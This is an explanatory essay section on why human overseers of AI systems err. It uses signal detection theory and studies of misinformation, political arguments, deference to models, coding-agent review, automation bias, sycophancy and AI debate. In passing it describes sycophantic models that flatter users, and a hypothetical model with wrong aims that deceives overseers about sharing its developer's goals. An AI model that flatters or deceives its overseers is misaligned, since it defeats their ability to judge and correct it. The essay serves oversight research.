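The largest analysis of this kind, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. Participants were right 68% of the time, with an average sensitivity of 1.19, and had no overall tendency to say "true" or "false".

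Participants who scored higher on the CRT, the experiments' measure of analytic thinking, discriminated better. A difference of two standard deviations in CRT score corresponded to a difference of 0.66 in sensitivity. Congeniality made participants readier to accept. Over a similar range, it lowered the criterion by 0.29, with a 95% credible interval from 0.22 to 0.37. (Sultan and colleagues report this as a positive number because they score bias in the opposite direction from c.) Its estimated effect on discrimination was 0.10, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.20, so it may have no effect there. The typical participant therefore had the same kind of bias as Overseer B, but a much smaller one, since B's criterion shifts by 2.0.

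Sultan and colleagues also found some support for Kahan's hypothesis. Congeniality moved the criterion more among analytic participants, by an extra 0.16 (interval 0.09 to 0.24) for a two-standard-deviation increase in CRT score. They call the effect small and advise caution. The evidence also has weaknesses, because eight of the 31 studies lacked CRT scores, which the researchers replaced with averages, and because GPT-4 rated which party each headline favoured. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that an earlier signal-detection analysis by Batailler and others found no such effect. Stagnaro and colleagues found none for numeracy either.

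If the effect is real, it is still compatible with Pennycook and Rand's finding that reflective people believe fewer congenial falsehoods. The table shows the acceptance rates that Sultan and colleagues' estimates imply for people one standard deviation above and below the average CRT score, judging headlines one standard deviation more or less congenial than average. It leaves out effects that might be zero.

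| Headline | More reflective people accept | Less reflective people accept |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 80% | 74% |
| Congenial and false | 25% | 41% |
| Uncongenial and true | 68% | 66% |
| Uncongenial and false | 15% | 33% |

Reflective people accept far fewer false headlines of either slant than other people do. But they are hardly any better at accepting true headlines that go against their politics, because their greater caution and stronger bias cancel out most of the benefit of their greater sensitivity to whether a headline is true. A company that hires reflective raters should therefore worry more about them rejecting correct answers they dislike than about them accepting wrong answers they like. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes a similar result, in which partisanship affected judgements of real news more than judgements of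 fake news, even among people who had scored well on a reasoning test.

The rates in the table differ by roughly 10 points between congenial and uncongenial headlines, and a bias of that size would be hard to detect in one rater. To measure a 10-point gap with a standard error of 5 points, a company would need about 200 test items of each slant. It could more easily pool the verdicts of many raters and measure the bias of the group.

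Sultan and colleagues also found no clear evidence that more educated participants were better at telling true headlines from false, though they were slightly more likely to accept both. Participants from Mechanical Turk had a sensitivity 0.6 higher than those from Lucid, nearly as large as the difference associated with analytic thinking. The researchers suggest that Lucid's users may have engaged less with the task or had less experience of it. If so, a company hiring raters might gain more from checking whether they are paying attention than from asking for degrees.

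### How a prior belief moves the criterion

Separating criterion from sensitivity shows that B leans towards her own side, but not why. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) had raised this problem before the dispute with Gawronski, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. They criticise the two standard experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods but vary whether the conclusion is congenial, as Kahan did when he varied whether climate sceptics were said to have done well on the CRT. In the other, they attribute the same information to a congenial or an uncongenial source, such as a political party.

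Random assignment shows the effect of a motive only if switching the conclusion changes nothing else that could affect people's reasoning. Tappin and colleagues argue that it often changes other things too. The most obvious candidate is how well the conclusion fits what a participant already believes.

Signal detection theory can put a number on the effect of a prior belief. Suppose a rater wants only to be right as often as possible, and thinks that a proportion p of the arguments of some kind are correct. Her best criterion is

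c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

If p is 50%, the formula gives zero. With B's d′ of 1.26, it gives −1.0 when p is 78% and +1.0 when p is 22%. A rater with no stake in politics would therefore give the same verdicts as B if she believed that 78% of the arguments for one side were sound and 22% of those for the other.

She might even be right about that. If 78% of the congenial arguments and 22% of the uncongenial ones were sound, she would be right 82% of the time with her shifting criterion and 74% with a neutral one. The shifting criterion reduces her accuracy in the example because half the arguments of each slant are flawed. Nearly all the experiments Sultan and colleagues pooled also used equal numbers of true and false headlines, which they acknowledge is unlike the news people see online. Participants in such an experiment would look biased if they relied on sensible expectations from outside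 it. Pennycook and Rand defend stricter standards for surprising claims in a similar way, according to an article in Nautilus.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. In the six experiments where participants reported familiarity, Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if they had seen it before. The effect on readiness to accept was 1.03, more than three times that of congeniality. People probably see more news that suits their politics, so some of the congeniality effect may be a familiarity effect. A rater who has often seen the claim that minimum wages don't reduce employment might approve it only because it is familiar.

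Gawronski accepts that partisan bias need not come from motive, although *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* (2024), which he wrote with two colleagues, argues that the bias is a driving force in misinformation. *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,423 people. Gawronski told PsyPost that the team had found "very little evidence" for motivated reasoning or wishful thinking. He attributed the bias to overconfidence and to people's failure to recognise the limits of their knowledge. So the two sides of the measurement dispute agree more about the causes of the bias than the titles of their papers suggest.

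Some evidence still favours a motive. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what people expected the facts to be, most of the partisan advantage remained. A company could test for motive more directly by telling its raters that exactly half of the planted arguments on each side were flawed. If raters trusted the company and had leaned because of a prior belief about how often each side is right, they should then move their criteria towards zero. Motive would be a strong candidate to explain any leaning that remained.

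### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Headlines contain little reasoning, but an overseer often has to judge a whole argument. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments, published in *Cognition*, in which the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann studied short political arguments. Participants rated how true they thought eight claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, and how good an argument about each claim was. Good arguments offered statistics or causal explanations, while bad ones mostly restated the claim, or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

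Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much as argument quality did. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before being asked about their beliefs, and the results were the same. The third experiment included inconsistent arguments, which mixed evidence for and against their own conclusions. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with different conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning.

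Whether belief matters more than argument quality depends on the size of the difference in belief. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 152 Americans. Each step towards agreement on a seven-point belief scale raised an argument's rating by about a third of a point on a six-point quality scale, or 1.95 points from one end to the other. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority and 0.79 higher than inconsistent arguments. A difference of about two and a half steps in belief was therefore enough to offset an argument's inconsistency. Belief outweighs quality for people at the extremes, but quality may matter more for people with mild opinions.

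*Limited not lazy*, a study of people with implausible beliefs, predicts that strong and weak evidence should persuade a lazy, uncritical reader equally. Deans-Browne's participants noticed the difference, so they were not simply lazy. They noticed it about as well for arguments they agreed with as for those they opposed, which also counts against the idea that people scrutinise only unwelcome arguments. That similarity depends somewhat on the method, though. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a talk about an early version of the work, Deans-Browne and Singmann reported that, in a signal-detection analysis, people told good arguments from bad ones better when they believed the claims more strongly.

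In a conference paper on memory and the evaluation of arguments, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) think that rating an argument by its conclusion need not be irrational, even though the instructions asked how well the evidence supported that conclusion. They cite a probabilistic model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs properly affect how strong an argument seems. For example, a reader with good independent grounds for a conclusion could reasonably find the evidence for it more credible.

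Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also tested whether congenial arguments bring supporting knowledge to mind, which readers then credit to the argument itself. If so, people should falsely remember reading congenial points that the argument never made. In a surprise memory test, 112 participants did this slightly for inconsistent arguments and not at all for good ones, so it can't be the main explanation. The researchers suspect that people partly update rationally on the evidence and, when an argument is too complex, partly replace a hard question (does this evidence support the conclusion?) with an easy one (is the conclusion believable?). This replacement is closer to inattention than to motive. It would also explain why bias fell when Gustafsson and colleagues printed the percentages in their table.

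Even a rational use of prior belief can be a problem in scalable oversight. When a rater has to decide whether an answer is correct, her prior belief is legitimate evidence. But the developer shows her an argument from a system that knows more than she does so that she can learn from it. If she grades the argument mainly by its conclusion, the developer mostly learns what she already believed.

### Selective laziness

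The psychologist Hugo Mercier and his colleagues propose a different account, in which people are lax about their own arguments and demanding about other people's. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and his co-author Dan Sperber described a person reasoning alone as both biased and lazy. She looks for reasons to support what she already thinks and doesn't bother to check whether they are any good. Mercier and Sperber believe reasoning works much better between people, where someone else does the checking.

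Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by asking 237 Mechanical Turk workers to answer five short logic problems and justify each answer. The workers then saw every problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly switched the two, so that each worker saw her real answer and argument attributed to someone else, and an answer she had not given attributed to her.

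Of the workers, 47% did not notice that the argument was their own, and 56% of these rejected it. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than those for right ones (41%). The share with the right answer to that problem rose from 41% to 62%.

Seeing the problem a second time might have caused this improvement. Trouche and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 174 people, in which they asked for a quick intuitive answer and then a justification before playing the trick. Among those who missed the switch, the share with the right answer to the switched problem fell from 53% to 43% after they justified their answers, then rose to 64% when they judged the same arguments presented as someone else's.

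While justifying their intuitive answers, these people kept 76% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, if keeping an answer counts as accepting it, their d′ was about zero and their criterion about −0.8. When they thought the arguments were another person's, they accepted 57% of those for right answers and 31% of those for wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a criterion of about 0.2. They became both harder to persuade and better at telling good arguments from bad.

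Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that the results come only from people who missed the switch, which is a weakness because those who noticed it tended to be better at the problems. The people who remained may not have been paying much attention. General inattention would explain why they missed the switch and were so uncritical of their own answers, but not why they became more discriminating when they thought the argument was someone else's.

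This may be encouraging for oversight mainly when a rater disagrees with the AI, because Trouche and colleagues think that whether people agree with an argument's conclusion matters more than whether they wrote the argument. They cite earlier research with logic problems in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it, whoever had made them, and were poor at telling valid ones from invalid ones. On this view, a rater who has already reached the same answer as the AI will check its argument no more carefully than one she wrote herself. Mercier accordingly expects reasoning to give better results the more people's opinions conflict.

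The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from logic problems, which contain an error that a careful reader can find. Researchers have not found that people discriminate worse when they agree with headlines or political arguments. An AI's mathematical proof resembles the logic problems, whereas its reply about the minimum wage partly resembles the logic problems and partly the political arguments. A company could learn how its own raters behave by asking for their answers before showing them the AI's, then comparing their d′ on replies that agree with their answers and replies that don't.

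## Which failure appears when people check the work of AI systems?

People who check an AI system's work often know roughly how often the system is right, so they may reach a wrong verdict by reasonably deferring to a source with a good record, rather than through inattention or motivation. Suppose a model is right on three in four two-choice questions, and a rater whose own hunches are right 55% of the time disagrees with it. Taken separately, the odds are 3 to 1 that the model is right and about 1.2 to 1 that she is. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model's answer is about 71% likely to be right, so she should accept it. A rater who defers whenever they disagree will approve all of the model's wrong answers, even if she thinks about each one and doesn't care which answer wins.

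Her deference is sensible if she needs an answer to act on. But her verdict would be the same whether the model was right or wrong, so the developer learns nothing from it.

### Did people evaluate the model or defer to it?

In 2022, Bowman and others reported that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that the participants' techniques, such as cross-examining the model, had contributed. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed the simpler explanation that people answered the questions they knew the answers to and deferred to the model on the rest.

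A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, without anyone evaluating an argument, if the person answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the others, which gives her 47.5% alone. A model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question gets 70% alone. If she copies the model instead of guessing, she gets 79%. If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy gets 98.6%, so she adds only 0.6 percentage points.

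On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite if cross-examination had produced the improvement, but people presumably talk longest about the questions they find hardest, so the pattern doesn't show that talking was useless.

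Bowman and others also used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, with a time limit too short to read a whole story. On these questions, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that participants could hardly have known the answers in advance, so the strategy would not have helped them. But people with the model still beat the model alone on QuALITY, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover this.

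The paper has two versions. Most of the figures here come from the longer 2025 version, which calls the two new experiments Study 1 and Study 2. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), presents Study 1 as a preliminary experiment and gives the reanalysis more prominence. In it, Recchia and colleagues stress that their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

### A model that was right on three questions in four

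For Study 1, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and gave each person one two-choice question from each subject. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when prompted directly beforehand.

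Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have got 75% by copying its original answers, a statistically significant difference. On the 192 questions the model had answered wrongly, 72 participants ended up with the right answer. Combined with the 71% overall accuracy, this implies roughly the following counts, if few people finished undecided.

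| Participant's final answer | Model's original answer right | Model's original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 473 | 120 |
| Disagreed with the model | 103 | 72 |

Participants therefore accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about 0.6 and their criterion about −0.6, which means they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and fairly ready to accept either. They would have given more correct verdicts by deferring more, because the most accurate criterion for someone with a sensitivity of 0.6, judging answers that are right three times in four, is about −1.8.

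Their verdicts still had some value. The answers they accepted were right about 80% of the time (473 of 593), compared with 75% for all the model's answers and about 59% for those they rejected (103 of 175). A developer who kept only the accepted answers would have a somewhat more accurate set than the model produced. A rater who accepted every answer would score higher than these overseers but wouldn't improve the set. Beating the model's accuracy is a useful test for a human-AI team, but an overseer can fail it and still provide information.

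Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people's accuracy improved. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, the arguments helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

The arguments also made people more cautious. Those who read them raised their odds on the model's original answer by a factor of about 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others. Someone who started at even odds and learned only that the model was right three times in four should have tripled their odds. Both groups had other evidence from their conversations, and nobody told them the exact rate, but the comparison suggests that people who hadn't seen the opposing argument trusted the model somewhat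 too much. However, the group that read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, which Recchia and colleagues attribute partly to the model usually being right.

Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference to their answers. To earn it, a participant had to question the model in a way that would improve an AI's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points when the AI imitated the method on 72 other questions. Nobody succeeded, although one participant's unusually long conversations raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Because the bonus didn't reward correct answers, the result is weak evidence of how raters would perform if a company paid them to be right.

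Participants also took a newer version of the CRT, with questions such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died. Their scores had no clear relationship with accuracy. If failing to think twice had caused most of the errors, reflective people should have done better, as they did with headlines. But four questions are too few to measure one person's accuracy well, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Numeracy correlated with accuracy at 0.25, but it did not predict the results in the fuller statistical models.

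Motivated reasoning probably does not explain these errors, since few people care which of two Lojban sentences is grammatical. Some participants may have been inattentive. They typically spent seven minutes on a question, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that some were less committed than others. But closer attention could help only if it revealed a mistake that a layperson could recognise. Of the 72 people who were right when the model's original answer was wrong, 40 had noticed contradictions in its statements, combined those statements in different ways, or both. In another 20 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

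### Twenty minutes of research

Study 2 gave people more opportunity to find mistakes. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork and paid them $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, revised the probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

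The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Experts looked at the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

More worryingly, research on average raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so they weren't ignoring what they found. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports their existing beliefs. In the conference version, they quote explanations from the freelancers that suggest how it happened. Several had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and become more confident. Another found a legal question so difficult that they saw no choice but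 to side with GPT-4, since "more often than not, AI is correct".

A person who searches an answer for errors and finds none can rationally become more confident in it. Suppose a freelancer gives GPT-4's answer a 75% chance of being right. She expects to find a contradiction 40% of the time if the answer is wrong, and an apparent one 10% of the time if it is right. If she finds nothing, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and her confidence should rise to 82%. If she finds a contradiction, the odds fall by a factor of four and her confidence should drop to 43%. Since she expects to find nothing in 60% of wrong answers, her confidence will properly rise on most of them.

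But it should not rise on average. Measured in log-odds, as Recchia and colleagues measured it, her confidence in a wrong answer goes up by 0.41 when she finds nothing and down by 1.39 when she finds a contradiction. Over many wrong answers, the average change is

0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31.

The average can never be positive for someone who correctly estimates how likely each finding is. The freelancers' average was positive, so reasonable deference can't fully explain the result. They probably overestimated their chances of finding a mistake, and so read too much into not finding one. Alternatively, the 12 questions may have been unusual, and GPT-4 may have been wrong about them because the material online was misleading too.

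Neither explanation involves a motive, and "lazy" poorly describes someone who has spent 20 minutes on a question. But the freelancers may not have considered whether a page that supported part of GPT-4's explanation also supported its answer. An incorrect legal answer can contain several true statements about the law, and confirming them takes effort without testing the step that is wrong. The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

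Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points (about six questions), compared with four points (about two questions) for the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers without the lists. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but deference would produce the freelancers' narrower spread, because anyone who always followed GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%. Deference may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the best.

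Recchia and colleagues think that something similar could happen even if the overseer isn't shown the model's answer, because she may be able to guess it. They knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than letting a leading model argue for the answer it preferred. In the experiments where debate beat consultancy, the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges had much less reason to defer to them.

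### Supervising an agent that writes code

Overseers increasingly check finished work rather than answers to questions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that edits a program by itself. In two tasks, the agent's program was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail. In the last two, it had a "silent" fault that the tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

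In one task, the agent's program for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error. A participant could find it by reading the code or by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants had checked each time.

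| How far the checking went | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for some other specific problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |

The six cases in the first row look like plain inattention. The 23 in the second are harder to classify, because someone might ask the agent to check its own code either to save effort or because they can't think of a better test. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

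Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This fits the inattention account, but finding a fault also creates extra work, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing the two halves of the experiment is more informative. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before (on 92% and then 91% of these tasks), but more of them recognised the fault when they checked. Practice may have contributed to this improvement.

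Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but one of 11 when they had done a task with a correct program in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. It fits their earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One user examined a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another recognised the habit and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

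In ordinary work, it is sensible to check less after repeated success. It was a poor strategy in the experiment, because half of the programs that initially passed the tests had a silent fault. A programmer who expected the agent to fail much less often would have had good reason to stop checking early, but she would still have been wrong to feel sure of the result, since she knew the tests were incomplete.

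More attention from an overseer can help only if there are signs of an error to notice, and there often are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In most of those cases, none of the agents acted on the evidence, so an overseer who read and understood the record would have had a chance to intervene.

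### Automation bias and selective adherence

Researchers often describe errors like these as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of this tendency. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), it is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and it can have technical, psychological, social and organisational causes. The term therefore describes a kind of mistake without explaining it. A tired rater, a novice who trusts the expert system and a manager who wants the machine to be right could all show automation bias, and making them aware of it would probably help some more than others.

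Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested automation bias against selective adherence, in which people follow an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

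The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, about equally for human and algorithmic advice. In signal detection terms, their criterion for accepting advice depended on what it implied and which group the teacher belonged to. Motivation would produce this pattern, but so could a belief that the stereotype is accurate, without any wish for the teacher to do badly.

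A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias. If so, people can at least partly control this tendency. But the result doesn't show whether the officials had changed their expectations, thought harder or become worried about appearing prejudiced.

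*‘Just like I thought’* (*Public Administration Review*, 2023) found a similar preference among Dutch police officers who used a realistic imitation of a crime-prediction system. The officers were more inclined to trust and follow its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. This preference too could be reasonable, because an officer whose intuition is usually sound has a good reason to trust a recommendation more when it agrees with her. But she also gets little benefit from a system that might correct her mistakes, because she is least likely to follow it when she is wrong and it is right.

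### Do people prefer an AI that agrees with them?

Better evidence of a motive comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them. People often say they want AI to be truthful, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that they may not prefer truthful AI when they use it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both when they judged responses to hypothetical situations and when they talked with the AI themselves.

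In a later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

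This preference is difficult to explain by inattention, since people seem to have chosen the sycophantic AI for something they noticed and enjoyed. Deference doesn't explain it either. Prior beliefs could explain some of the higher quality ratings, because someone who thinks she behaved well in an argument with her sister will find advice more accurate if it says so. But feeling understood is a benefit in itself, whether or not the advice is correct.

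The results apply most directly to people who rate answers to their own questions, such as users who click a thumbs-up button. A contractor who grades replies to strangers gets no personal validation from flattery aimed at someone else, but she might still favour replies that agree with her opinions, as participants in the experiments on political arguments did. The 54.6% also doesn't measure an error rate for overseers, because choosing a companion for conversation is a different task from deciding whether a proof is valid.

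### Which motives are overseers likely to have?

Partisan motives probably matter in only a small part of oversight, because a rater who grades replies about surgery or computer code usually has no partisan stake in the answer. These motives remain a concern for replies on political subjects, such as the one about the minimum wage.

Other motives, such as having a favoured hypothesis, are more likely when the overseer works for the developer or uses the system in her own research. For example, a scientist who has argued for two years that a training method makes models more honest might ask an AI agent to analyse the latest results. She may run only the supplied tests if the agent reports that the method worked, but read every line of the code if it reports a failure. Mistakes that support her hypothesis would then survive more often than mistakes that count against it, whether she checked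 unevenly out of motive or because of a well-founded prior belief.

Another motive is wanting the product to ship. An employee who reviews a model before its release may know that a bad finding would delay the launch, disappoint colleagues and perhaps cost her money. Recchia and colleagues mention such institutional incentives as a reason overseers might believe a model too readily. Their experiments could not test this, because participants gained nothing from favoring one answer over the other. The same is true of the coding experiment, although participants there might have wanted to finish quickly. If so, they would have welcomed any passing result, and their behavior would have looked much like laziness.

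Overseers may also like the system. Someone who has worked with an AI assistant every day for months and found it helpful and pleasant may not want to conclude that it misled her. The sycophancy experiments make this plausible, but they measured people's reactions to short conversations, and no participant had to judge evidence against an AI they had come to like.

Recchia and colleagues give the example of an overseer who has to decide whether a model is telling the truth when it says it shares its developer's aims. These pressures could all affect her. Her theory may predict that the model shares those aims, her employer may hope so, and she may be fond of the model. She may also defer to it because it has been right about nearly everything else. But its record on questions of law or medicine is weak evidence about its aims. A model with the wrong aims might have just as good a record,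 and if it would also give the same assurance, the assurance should not change her mind at all.

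## Does hearing two AIs argue help a lazy judge, a motivated one, or both?

An overseer who hears from one AI system can accept its answer, reject it or take the time to check it. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for finding fault with the first. How much this helps the overseer depends on why she would otherwise have been wrong.

Suppose a rater who skims gives each reply two minutes, but would need ten to check everything in the minimum-wage reply. If the flaw could be anywhere, she has about a one in five chance of reaching it. If an opposing system tells her to compare hiring in the state with hiring in a neighbouring one, the check takes perhaps a minute, which leaves another minute for the first system's defence. If raters miss flaws through inattention, debate should help her a great deal, provided she spends those two minutes on the objection.

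If the judge is motivated, debate should help less. A rater who wants the law to have worked hears one argument she likes and one she doesn't, and she may accept the first and pick holes in the second. Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the classic experiment on this in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies. The students also read criticisms of each study and replies to them, much as a debate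 judge would.

Student supporters and opponents of the death penalty both rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more opposed. The students reported these changes themselves, which is weaker evidence than comparing their attitudes before and after.

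Some of this could be reasonable, because a surprising result is a fair reason to doubt a study. It is harder to justify growing more confident after reading two equally strong studies that disagree. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the penalty deters murder, which is odds of four to one. If she doubles her odds after reading the study she agrees with and cuts them by only a fifth after reading the other, she ends at 6.4 to one, or 86%. She has used her opinion twice, first to set her starting odds and then to decide how much weight to give each study.

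The experiment does not show how a motivated judge would respond to a demonstrable mistake, since neither study contained one. In most debates about facts, one side is wrong, and a good opponent can point out where. Gustafsson's experiment with printed percentages suggests that at least some partisans accept an unwelcome answer when it is plain.

Debate could also make a motivated judge more accurate without making her less motivated. Suppose it improved the sensitivity of Overseer B, the hypothetical judge who leaned towards arguments she liked, enough to raise her accuracy from 65% to 74%, but didn't change her criteria. The share of her mistakes that favoured her own side would rise from 93% to 96%. Reporting only accuracy would make this look like a reduction in bias.

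### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

Most debate experiments imitate a game that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. The proposal rests on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the winning strategy.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them. But the opponent can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and if those add up to 78,500, at least one must be wrong. The opponent names a half whose total is wrong, the debater has to split that half too, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. This is the extreme case of an opponent making a claim easy to check, since the judge has only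 had to add totals and check one number.

Irving and colleagues express a debate of two statements as a formula. Let q be the question, x the first system's argument and y the second system's reply. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with the first system and 0 if she doesn't. The first system can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

So a debater needs an argument that survives every possible reply. Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a very wide range of problems, including whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with limited turns. They call this an analogy and say each setting has to be tested to see whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

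Under this formula, an inattentive judge may be good enough, as long as she makes the last small check. But for a strongly motivated judge, H could equal 1 for every reply y whenever x supports the conclusion she wants. No reply could then defeat a falsehood she likes, and lying would be as easy as telling the truth. The proof avoids this difficulty because its judge is chosen to suit the problem, but a company has to use the raters it can find.

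In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the judge was a program with no preferences. It had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Having two debating systems reveal the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither system could misreport a pixel, so the judge never had to decide whom to trust.

### From hidden stories to real opinions

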